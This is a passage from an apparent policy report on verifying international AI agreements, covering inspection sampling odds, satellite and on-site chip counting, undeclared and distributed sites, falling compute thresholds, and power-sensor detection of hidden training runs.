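If they draw three new sites each year, without regard to earlier visits, the chance over three years is

1 − (1 − 0.075)³ ≈ 21%

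At that rate, it would take 39 years to reach a 95% chance of having visited the site with the violation. If inspectors never repeated a site, they would cover the whole list in 14 years, but the host would know that they would not return to a site they had already visited. If inspectors would notice the violation on only half of their visits to the site, the yearly chance of detecting it falls to less than 4%.

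In the example above of Coe and Vaynman's first condition, A had to catch at least 22% of attempts to cheat. With 40 sites, inspectors would need nine random visits a year to reach that level, if one period is a year and a visit to a violating site always reveals the violation. Three visits would deter only a state that had little to gain from cheating or a great deal to lose from being caught. Inspectors can improve the odds without a larger quota if satellite pictures or power data help them pick out suspicious sites.

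Sampling works much better inside a building, because inspectors can check hundreds of chips in one visit. Suppose they draw 300 entries at random from the register of chips, ask to see each chip, and find that all 300 match. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The inspectors can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the chips are missing. The same 300 checks would be enough for a site with 20,000 chips or 200,000, but 1% of a larger site is more chips. At a site with 100,000 chips, almost 1,000 could still be missing, or about 14 full racks at 72 chips each. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips.

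The calculation holds only if the inspectors choose the register entries themselves and draw single chips from across the whole site. Checking four full racks would cover nearly 300 chips but could easily miss a diversion, because a host who diverted chips would probably take whole racks. Sampling from the register also finds only missing chips. To find unregistered ones, inspectors have to pick chips at random in the hall and look them up in the register.

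Both calculations apply only to declared sites. Inspectors who draw from a list of 40 cannot select an undeclared 41st site, whether they make three visits a year or visit every listed site weekly. Nor can they sample chips that were never registered. Both an honest state and one that keeps everything forbidden elsewhere would be expected to have perfect results at their declared sites.

Inspections at declared sites still make cheating harder. A state that cannot cheat at its declared data centers has to build or convert another one, supply it with power and keep its staff quiet, and satellites or spies could detect any of these steps. How much harder cheating becomes depends on how good this outside observation is, which inspectors cannot learn from clean inspections at declared sites, however many they carry out.

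### Small steps and costly signals

Coe and Vaynman's model does not assume trust. They argue that if detection is likely enough, it does not matter whether the other side has hostile aims. An older line of thought instead treats inspection as a way for rivals to learn each other's aims.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method he called graduated reciprocation. One state announces a series of small conciliatory steps, explains their purpose and carries them out on schedule, without first bargaining over what it will get in return. It invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. Each step must be easy to observe and small enough that the state could still defend itself if the rival took advantage. The steps get larger if the rival reciprocates. If the rival exploits one, the state responds firmly to that act and then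 tries again.

On June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that banned such tests. Admirers of Osgood's idea often cite the episode, and the timing fits. But Kennedy's conciliatory step led to agreement on tests that each side could detect from outside its rival's territory, without inspectors. It did not save the ban on underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

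Osgood did not fully explain why a suspicious rival should believe a small gesture. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked on this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his account, a state may be trustworthy, meaning that it prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, or it may be waiting for a chance to exploit the other's trust. Its rival cannot see which. A concession is informative only if a trustworthy state would make it and an untrustworthy one would not. If *c* is what the concession costs and *b* is the benefit of being believed, then

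*c* < *b* for the trustworthy state, and *c* > *b* for the untrustworthy one

So the concession must be small enough for an honest state to risk and large enough to deter a dishonest one from making it. This is hard to achieve because a state that plans to cheat may gain more from being believed. Kydd applied the idea to Gorbachev's concessions of the late 1980s, such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan and large unilateral troop cuts. A government still planning to dominate Europe would have been unlikely to make them.

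Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is honest. An honest rival would offer a guided tour of a data center nine times in ten. A cheating rival would offer one eight times in ten, because it can choose what to show. After the offer, the government should raise its estimate only to 53%. If a cheating rival would make the offer only two times in ten, the estimate should rise to 82%, even though the visit might look the same on television.

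A step is informative only if cheating makes it more of a burden. An expensive step may not meet this condition. Hercules had to fence its plant at Magna for the Soviet inspectors, but a company with banned motors inside could have built the same fence. A short-notice inspection meets the condition if the violation is at a declared site, since the host would have to stop it, move it or risk discovery. If the violation is at an undeclared site, a cheating host can accept the inspection as easily as an honest one. A list of data centers has some value as a signal because an honest state loses little by publishing a complete one, while a cheating state must either reveal the site it wants to hide or publish a false statement that others may one day disprove.

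### Secrets cannot be taken back

The case for starting small assumes that a state can stop if a step goes badly. This was roughly true of some of the European measures, since a government could stop announcing its exercises and be nearly as well protected as before. It is less true of inspections, because ending the visits doesn't erase what the inspectors have already learned.

Planners noticed the difficulty early. In its 1951 estimate, the CIA assumed that disclosure would proceed in phases and recommended limiting inspectors so that they would not learn in one phase what the plan reserved for a later one. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the Soviet Union told the United Nations in 1959 that foreign inspectors might use what they learned against its security while disarmament was incomplete. It therefore proposed tying the degree of inspection to the degree of disarmament. A state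 would then reveal more only as it and its rivals had fewer weapons with which to exploit the information. States that opened their data centers without limiting anything would not have that protection.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host that ends inspections is in the same position in a conflict as if it had never allowed them. A real host would not be, because the other side would still know what it had learned. A real host therefore has more reason to hesitate before allowing inspections than the formula suggests.

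This creates a problem for any plan in stages. The early steps are easy to fake, so they provide little evidence of good faith. The later steps provide better evidence but reveal secrets the host cannot take back. A host might give up secrets over several stages and get nothing in return if the process stopped before detection was good enough to support an agreement. A cheating rival could take part in the early stages, learn what it could from its own visits, and leave before the later ones.

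The objection is weaker for some secrets than for others. Operators replace AI chips every few years, so a detailed picture of a hall soon goes out of date, while a military site's weak points may stay the same for decades. The objection is much stronger for model weights, because a copied model keeps working for whoever took it. Leaving also has a disadvantage for the host. In Coe and Vaynman's model, openly shutting the inspectors out warns the other side immediately, which secret cheating would not. Even so, the objection gives a state good reason to ask what each step would be worth if no further step followed.

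### Does better analysis help?

Daley argues that artificial intelligence would not let inspectors escape the trade-off, because better analysis improves both detection and espionage. AI might help inspectors learn more about compliance from the same access by finding patterns in power readings, network records or photographs that they would otherwise miss. Daley has in mind an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size, and a jointly run secretariat checks chip records. A tool that can detect an undeclared run in those records might also reveal how efficiently a laboratory trains its models.

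Daley adds a political feedback loop. Limits on what inspectors may see leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents use to demand more access, and more access reveals more secrets. An improvement in one part of the system can therefore make another part worse.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises both *τ* and *W* for a given amount of data. Whether that makes a deal harder depends on which rises faster. Suppose a new method doubles both the chance of detection and what the inspecting party learns about other matters. The two sides could then halve the data they hand over and be roughly where they started. If detection improved more than espionage, they could cut the data further and both would be better off. Daley's argument holds only if espionage improves faster than detection or the amount of data stays fixed.

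Technology has eased the trade-off before, as with the satellites behind SALT I and the neutron and X-ray measurements under the INF Treaty. Seismology is closest to Daley's subject because it involved better analysis of data. Foster's lower estimate of unidentified Soviet events in 1963 drew on recent American research into reading seismic records, and over roughly the same period the Western request fell from about 20 inspections to seven. Better analysis seems to have reduced the access Washington demanded, which is the opposite of Daley's loop, though not by enough to satisfy Khrushchev.

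But an earthquake record contains little besides the size, place and character of a tremor, and the INF instruments measured one or two things. Data center logs contain a lot of other information, which makes Daley's warning more plausible for AI than for most weapons, especially for logs that the inspecting party keeps. A government that receives detailed records today can study them again in five years with much better tools. It would then learn more about past violations, though too late for that to be of much use, and perhaps a good deal about the host's methods that neither side had expected. A host that agreed to share records because current tools could extract little from them would have underestimated how much it was revealing.

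The danger is smaller if the inspecting party never gets the records. An instrument or a neutral body could examine them at the site, report only whether the host had kept its promise, and then delete them. Coe and Vaynman say that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off entirely, but only if both states trust it to report cheating and to keep spies out. The CIA infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq, who were supposed to be such a body.

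## What declarations, visits and cameras would show

In the first four stages of access, inspectors see buildings, machines and chips, but don't read the host's logs or connect instruments to its servers. They have to judge from what they see whether the host is keeping its promise. This works fairly well for promises about how many chips a site holds, but badly for promises about what the chips have been doing.

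### Stage 1: declarations and satellite images

Outsiders can learn a good deal before a host declares anything. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find data centers and estimate their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. They can tell a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They also identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans, which requires images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

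The cooling equipment has to carry away the heat that the computers produce, so its capacity indicates how much power they can draw. If a site has *n* cooling units that can each remove *q* megawatts of heat, the computing equipment can use about

*P* = *n* × *q* / *o*

megawatts, where *o* allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The analysts then divide *P* by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment, to get the number of chips.

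Epoch AI estimated that a Google site in Omaha had 210.5 megawatts of cooling, based on its seven cooling towers with two fans each. This almost exactly matched a permit. Other estimates are rougher. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the formula predicts. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure, and it expects four out of five power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It had partly tuned its method on the same comparison figures, so errors at new sites may be larger. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the analysts at first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

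If a site has 100,000 chips of a known type, an estimate that is off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction could fall between about 71,000 and 140,000. The chip type is usually unknown too, so analysts infer it from which chips the owner was buying shortly before the building opened.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied the method to one of China's largest AI sites, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They excluded the northern zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two zones they found four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapor above a cooling tower and colored "ghosts" around moving fans helped them conclude that three of the four were running. They calculated that these three held about 113,000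 chips, using estimates of Huawei's chip sales and allowing four months for delivery and installation. The chips would have the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom. If the Chinese government declared half the true number of chips at Horinger, satellite images would not clearly show that the declaration was false, although a declaration of 500,000 chips would be easy to reject.

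Countries also differ in how much they publish. American towns often put building and air-quality permits online, and these can list every backup generator. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, analysts could compare six estimates of total power, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. They have much less to compare for Chinese sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has mapped more than 1,000 facilities there and puts the total at over 24 gigawatts, including data centers that do no AI work.

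Even a perfect power estimate would leave out some basic facts. Developers rent chips from other companies under agreements that are often secret, so the user of a building may be unknown. Some buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard design is one of these, and it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could add up to a lot of computing. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. (The 15% figure that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July counted chips, not capacity.)

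A declaration would supply much of this information, because the host would state the type and number of chips, who owns them and who uses them. Other states could then look for contradictions. If they found one, they would need a method both sides could repeat. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to read the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model rather than publishing it.

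Declaring a large commercial site would reveal little that a rival's analysts could not already estimate, partly from satellite images. Declaring small sites and those that work for the government would reveal much more, because a rival could use the addresses to target them. A state that regretted its declaration could stop updating it, and the chip numbers would be out of date within a few years, but the rival would still know where the buildings were.

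### Stage 2: invited visits

On a guided tour, visitors could confirm that a building is a data center, identify the cooling system and the server models, and see roughly how full the halls are. Knowing the type of cooling and the type of chip would remove two large sources of error from a satellite estimate.

Visitors would learn more if they had the building plans with them. The plans could come from permit applications, which sometimes include blueprints, or from the host. The visitors could count the halls, pace out their length and check where the main power cables and cooling pipes go. If the plan showed six halls and the tour passed through four, they would know they had missed two. A host could prepare a false plan, but it would have to match the building's outline and rooftop cooling equipment, which anyone can see from above.

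The host chooses the day and route of a visit, so it can clear a hall beforehand or leave one off the route. Visitors also cannot tell whether the machines were doing the same work the week before.

A tour may also reveal more than the host intends, because operators reuse their designs. Epoch AI identified Amazon's buildings in Mississippi by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana, but it cannot yet estimate the computing power of Amazon's standard buildings from above. If foreign engineers toured one and counted the racks in each hall, they could make a fair guess at the computing power of every building of that design, across perhaps 20 sites.

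The host could not take back what visitors had learned by canceling the next tour. The information would stay useful until the operator changed its design or refitted its halls. To limit the loss, the host could show a building of an unusual or outdated type, but the visitors would then learn less about the sites that mattered. It could also plan the route to avoid the network equipment, since how an operator connects its chips is one of the more valuable things visitors could see.

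### Stage 3: counting and identifying chips

In a short-notice inspection, inspectors can compare the host's register with the machines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version in which each state keeps a register of its chips, updates it when someone sells one, and lets inspectors look for a random sample.

Counting racks would be quick but would not show whether the chips inside were the declared ones. Inspectors would need to check serial numbers or other identifiers, which is hard because a chip in a working server usually sits under a metal cooling part. They could read the label on the server and trust that it matched the contents, or ask a technician to remove and open the server, which would interrupt its work. Software could also report the chip's identifier, but the report would come from a machine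 that the host controls.

Some chips, including the H100, contain a secret key that could make such an answer harder to fake. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would protect this key from a capable state, and anyone who extracted it could make another chip pass for the original. A sensible inspection would probably use software to check most of the sample and open a few servers chosen at random by the inspectors. The INF inspectors at Votkinsk had a similar right to have some missile canisters opened.

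Physical checks are slow but manageable. If each took ten minutes, one team would need 50 hours to check the sample of 300 chips described earlier, about as long as a Vienna Document inspection.

Inspectors can also compare the register with the site's power use. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 5,000 H100s need about six megawatts, so 100,000 need about 120. If a site with 100,000 registered H100s regularly drew 180 megawatts, the host would have to explain what was using the other 60. This comparison would help inspectors find large numbers of unregistered chips, which they cannot find by sampling from the register.

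*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, the highest of its four feasibility ratings, meaning that working systems already exist. It rates chip registers one step lower because they still need engineering work. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly says that inspections like those under START could begin almost immediately. MIRI published Scher and Thiergart's study and wants an international agreement to halt or limit AI development.

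These ratings rest on published work and conversations with experts, not on trials in which a host tried to deceive inspectors. The taxonomy refers to a scheme with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest level supplements short-notice inspections with destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring against active deception, and the researchers who proposed it said it was not yet feasible. Inspectors could count a cooperative host's chips now, but their count would be less certain to expose a state that had spent a year preparing for them.

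The host would reveal exactly how many chips of each type it had, how it arranged them and how much room it had left for more. With short notice, it would also have less time to cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. The host could refuse further inspections later, but its rival would still have a good idea of how much computing power the host country could mobilize until enough new chips had been added to make the old counts useless.

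### What a chip count can limit

Suppose inspectors confirm that a site has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that capacity, the site performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

and reaches 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The count therefore sets an upper limit on what the site could do. At the same utilization, it could perform at most about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year.

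The limit depends on the type of chip as much as on the number. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| Site | Chips | Peak operations per second for each chip | Time to reach 10²⁶ at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 29 days |
| The same number of newer Nvidia B200s | 100,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 6 days |
| Horinger, as estimated from outside | Equal to 81,000 H100s | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 18 days (10 to 41) |
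| A small site | 5,000 | 10¹⁵ | 579 days |

The rates for the B200 and the H100 assume calculations with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, these chips perform about half as many operations a second. An inspector who has identified every chip still does not know which format the operator uses.

If an agreement banned unannounced training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a yearly visit to the site in the example could not rule one out. Twelve such runs would fit between two visits. If there were only one, an inspector arriving on a random day would have an 8% chance of being there during it, and would see the same busy racks as on any other day. Monthly visits would bring inspectors into the hall during almost every run, but the inspectors would be no better able to recognize one.

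Counting chips would be enough if the site had too few for the banned activity. With fewer than about 8,000 of these chips, it could not perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, so states could agree to limit the number of chips at each site and send inspectors to count them. But companies use very large numbers of the same chips to serve customers, and a limit that low would shut down or break up much of a legitimate industry. Governments that want to keep large data centers but ban some uses of them need evidence about what the chips are computing.

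### Stage 4: cameras, seals and exit checks

A count starts to go out of date when the inspectors leave, because the host can move chips in or out. Permanent monitoring keeps it accurate. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of the entrances would be possible within two years, and a data center's existing fences and cameras might be good enough if both sides could use them. Inspectors would be more likely to want their own cameras inside the halls, to watch the chips.

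Exit checks would have to be stricter than under the INF Treaty. Inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna could ignore any load too small to be a missile, but a few servers full of AI chips fit in a van. Still, a host would have to move thousands of chips to gain much. At 72 chips per rack, 5,000 chips fill about 70 racks, which would be difficult to take past the cameras unnoticed. Inspectors could accept some uncertainty about individual chips, which leave the building anyway for repair when they fail.

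Seals show whether someone has opened a door or a cabinet. They are a poor fit for racks in use, because technicians have to open the racks for repairs. They would work better on unused doors, stored spare parts and network cabinets that rarely need attention. If a technician had to break a seal, the cameras could record the work and an inspector could replace the seal on the next visit. As Scher and Thiergart point out, seals and cameras help detect tampering but do not prevent it, so states must also agree on what happens after a seal is broken.

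With all this in place, the inspecting party could say that a site had never held more than 100,000 chips during the year, but not whether the chips had trained a model or served customers. An exception would be if two states agreed to switch off part of their computing power during a crisis. Inspectors could then seal the power supply to a hall and point a camera at it to confirm that the chips inside had no power and so could not train anything. This would be expensive because the owner would lose the income from those chips.

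The host would reveal when new chips arrived, how often equipment broke down and how many people worked at night. American inspectors at Votkinsk similarly gained a running count of missiles that their treaty did not limit. The host could reveal less by keeping the recordings on site under joint seal and pointing the cameras away from screens.

This is perhaps the easiest of the four stages to leave without lasting harm. If the host removes the cameras, the inspecting party keeps its old recordings but quickly loses track of the chips. The removal would be a warning, but in the example above the host could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations 29 days later, which would leave other governments very little time to agree on a response.

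### Undeclared sites

Everything inspectors do at declared sites depends on the list of sites being complete. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a group of 5,000 AI chips if it already had them. The chips would need six megawatts, which would supply about 5,500 American homes but is not unusual for an industrial building. By a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than ten megawatts of capacity. Chips were also becoming about 1.6 times more efficient each year when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. If that rate continued for three years, the same computing would need only about one and a half megawatts.

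Large sites are much harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* emphasizes the huge chillers that keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating. Scher and Thiergart agree that searching for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. They expect this method to be unreliable for smaller sites and do not think an agreement should depend on it.

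The main proposal is to track chips rather than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and they depend on specialized machines that few companies can build. Inspectors could register each chip when it leaves the factory and follow it to a data center. A chip that went missing on the way would be evidence of a problem, even if nobody knew where it was. Whistleblowers could also help, since a secret project would need some of the hundreds or thousands of people with the right skills.

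This accounting might start with estimates like those for China. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, by the end of March 2026, and estimate that Horinger had used about 11% of them by August. An inspectorate would have to find the other 89% before it could say that none were at an undeclared site.

Tracking chips is the best answer to the problem of hidden sites, but it has a serious gap because companies bought millions of chips before anyone kept a central record. If inspectors traced 99% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted, about 200,000 would still be missing. A state that controlled all of them could reach 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, if they matched the chips in the example. The missing chips would matter less as they wore out and newer, registered chips replaced them, so tracking would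 become more valuable each year. A government that expects to need an agreement in 2030 has reason to start its register now.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer can split the chips for a training run across several sites. The 100,000 chips in the example could be at 20 sites with 5,000 each. One site alone would need 579 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so an inspector might reasonably dismiss it as too small. If the 20 sites worked together without any loss of speed, they would need 29 days.

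In practice, distance slows the run down because the chips must keep exchanging the corrections they make to the model, and links between sites carry less data than cables within a building. Scher and Thiergart consider a case in which splitting the run between 20 sites makes it 30% more expensive, and argue that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford this. If the run took 30% longer instead, it would last 38 days.

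Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centers by 2024, and Microsoft now designs its sites to share a single job. Both companies have fast private connections between their sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models had up to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), well below the size of the leading models, but they show that training across sites no longer requires a special network.

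MIRI warns that monitoring large data centers encourages cheaters to distribute training across smaller ones, and an agreement that covered only the largest sites would add to that incentive. States could lower the size at which a site must be declared, but they would then have many more sites to inspect, and more of them would belong to universities, hospitals and small companies that have no part in the competition between the great powers.

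Twenty sites are harder to keep secret than one. If each hidden site had a 10% chance of being discovered in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would be found is 88%. If each had a 2% chance, the figure falls to 33%. The argument therefore depends on how well a government can find small sites. It also does not apply to small sites that nobody has to declare, since their owners have nothing to hide until they connect the sites.

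A better reply is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, which could exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside. Answers to users' questions are mostly text and would fit through the slow connection, but the corrections that groups have to exchange during training are far larger and would not fit. Inspectors could check the network equipment and leave cameras to make sure nobody changed it, without having to read any code. This would place some limits on what the chips can do in stage 4 without showing inspectors what they are doing.

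The limits would also slow some permitted uses, such as generating video. They work only if training needs a lot of communication, and researchers are trying to reduce that need for ordinary commercial reasons. The taxonomy cites a warning that the long-term value of such limits is increasingly doubtful. They would probably be useful for a few years, which might be long enough to develop something better, but an agreement that relied on them would need regular revision.

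### Models that need less computing

The third limit is that an agreement restricting training above a fixed number of operations gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. The number is used as a sign of danger, but better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

Sam McCandlish, chief architect of the AI company Anthropic, provided evidence of this on December 4, 2026. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and some researchers had recommended raising it to 10²⁶, which would have put most of the year's Claude models below the threshold.

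Within a day, people were debating what this meant for inspections. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Some plans assume that states could safely share better training methods because they would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption fails if much smaller clusters are enough. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had thought, and that a pause in AI development therefore couldn't last as long.

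Vladimir Nesov replied on the same page that the statement covered most of the models, not all, and that the strongest might well have used more computing. He supposed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since then had cut the requirement to a third. A rival would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it, which would take almost five months with 20,000 of the chips in the example. His figures are guesses, but he is right that what matters is how much computing the most dangerous abilities require, and that McCandlish's statement does not settle this. The statement also covers only released models. Charts Anthropic published at about the same time include three unreleased internal models, and 机器之心 notes that the latest of them is considerably more capable than the company's best public model.

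Developers can also get around a threshold without inventing better methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists four ways. A developer can improve an existing model with a smaller amount of extra training, transfer abilities from a larger model to a new one, enlarge a model after its first training run, or let a finished model use more computing for each answer. The rules may not count any of these as a single large run. A limit on chips is harder to evade with these methods, because all four use chips, and the number of chips limits the total computing available for any purpose.

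But the number of chips needed for a given training run keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips for 29 days today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, few enough to fit in one of the small sites that are hard to find.

States could lower the threshold every year, though each reduction would bring more sites and companies under inspection. A stronger argument for counting chips is that better methods help everyone who has them, so whoever has the most chips can still build the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Counting chips at large data centers still makes sense if two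 rivals mainly want to keep each other from suddenly getting far ahead. The argument is much weaker if they want to prevent anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, because the computing needed for that ability keeps falling whoever is in the lead.

Some developers have begun to discuss limits on the models themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw several drawbacks, and noted that the measure does not reflect what models learn in a later stage, such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Better training methods would not make such a limit obsolete as they would a limit on computing, because it applies to the resulting model. But inspectors would have to test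 the model to check compliance, which they cannot do by counting chips or watching a door.

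## What monitoring of computation would show

A rack of AI chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering customers, because both jobs involve multiplying large tables of numbers. To tell which job the chips are doing, inspectors need instruments that measure signals from them, or a second computer that repeats the work.

Stage 5 differs in kind from the earlier stages because the evidence inspectors need is largely the same data the host wants to keep secret. At a missile base, the host could usually cover what it wanted to hide and leave the rest in view. But a record proving that a chip was used all afternoon to answer customers' questions would contain those questions, and anyone repeating the calculation would need the model's weights. Most designs for stage 5 therefore have a machine examine the secret data and report very little to the inspectors, which requires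 the two sides to agree on who may build the machine.

### Declared work and unexplained time

Baker and colleagues divide the task into two parts. Inspectors first check the host's declared uses. They confirm that the models and outputs came from the calculations the host describes, and that the models, data and code have any properties the agreement requires, such as having passed a safety test. Then they check that no undeclared computation took place, either at known data centers during time the host hasn't accounted for or at hidden data centers.

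The second part is a kind of bookkeeping. If a site can perform *C* operations in a year, and inspectors have confirmed how the host used a share *a* of that capacity, the operations left unexplained are

*U* = *C* × (1 − *a*)

The site with 100,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have to account for at least 92% of its capacity. If ten such sites could work together, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of their combined capacity. Inspectors also need to know how fast each declared job should run, because a job that runs slower than necessary leaves spare capacity that does not appear in the site's records. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

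They describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and several together would make up for one another's failures. If each layer had only a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, the six together would have an 88% chance.

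The layers are probably less independent than that. Taps and sensors would both need a secure facility to analyze their data, and whistleblower programs and interviews could both fail if the staff were few and loyal. Baker and colleagues drew on published work and 18 interviews with experts, and found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they expected that a state could get around the three technical layers until research had made substantial progress.

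### Power readings

The simplest instrument is a current sensor, which clamps around a chip's power cable and has no connection to its data. Inspectors can use it to recognize training because training repeats a cycle. The chips run the model on some examples, work backward through it to calculate how each weight should change, and then change the weights. Answering questions takes only the first of these phases. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the phase in which the weights change stands out most. Power dips briefly during this phase, probably because the chip is mainly moving numbers in and out of memory.

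Gargiulo and Kulp put their sensor on one Nvidia H200 chip and ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, memory use and power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) again measured the current of an H200, but recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that differed from it, so the method needs no examples of banned work. In all three studies, the experimenters also disguised some training as something else.

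| Study | What it measured | Overall result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026 | Nine built-in readings, once a second, on nine types of chip; 1,404 runs | 98.2% correct | 43% to 87% correct on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026 | Current in one H200; 930 five-second recordings, plus 680 with disguises | 97% correct on models new to the detector | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48% to 88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
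| Kimpson, November 2026 | Current in one H200; 23.4 hours | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes detected, with a median delay of three seconds |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a 29-day run would take between 40 and 94 days. A state that had decided to cheat might accept the delay, but it would have to escape detection throughout the longer run.

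These were small experiments. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips at once, and the other two studies used one. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once, but someone would have to test how well that works.

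Kimpson's method also depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out an ordinary activity, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, so inspectors would at least know that something was wrong. When the recording included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely and test the monitor afterward with training they had arranged themselves, although that test did not expose every bad recording.

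This kind of sensor can show the category of work, but not which model was running or for whom. The category might be enough for an agreement that banned only large training runs, but it would help little in checking that a company had tested a model before releasing it.

The inspecting party would want to own the sensor. Software under the host's control collects the chip's built-in readings, and the host could replace them with false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari's method works against a dishonest host only if the hardware prevents tampering. An outside sensor avoids this problem but could expose the host's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used the physical signals such a sensor measures to recover the structure and weights of models, and even users' text. They also found that their detector did nearly as well with only one in 256 of the measurements, so a host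 could reasonably insist on a slow sensor, which should pick up fewer of its secrets. The two governments could also revive the procedure from the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, in which the visitors would have sent two sets of equipment and let the host take them apart.

One meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes to look for the regular fluctuations that a large training run causes in a site's total power demand, against a background of smaller jobs. It tested the idea on simulated power data because real measurements from a data center were not available. The simulation came partly from a model that other researchers had built to study the stability of electricity grids. It is unknown how well the method works on a real site, with its cooling equipment and thousands of customers.

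### Taps on the network

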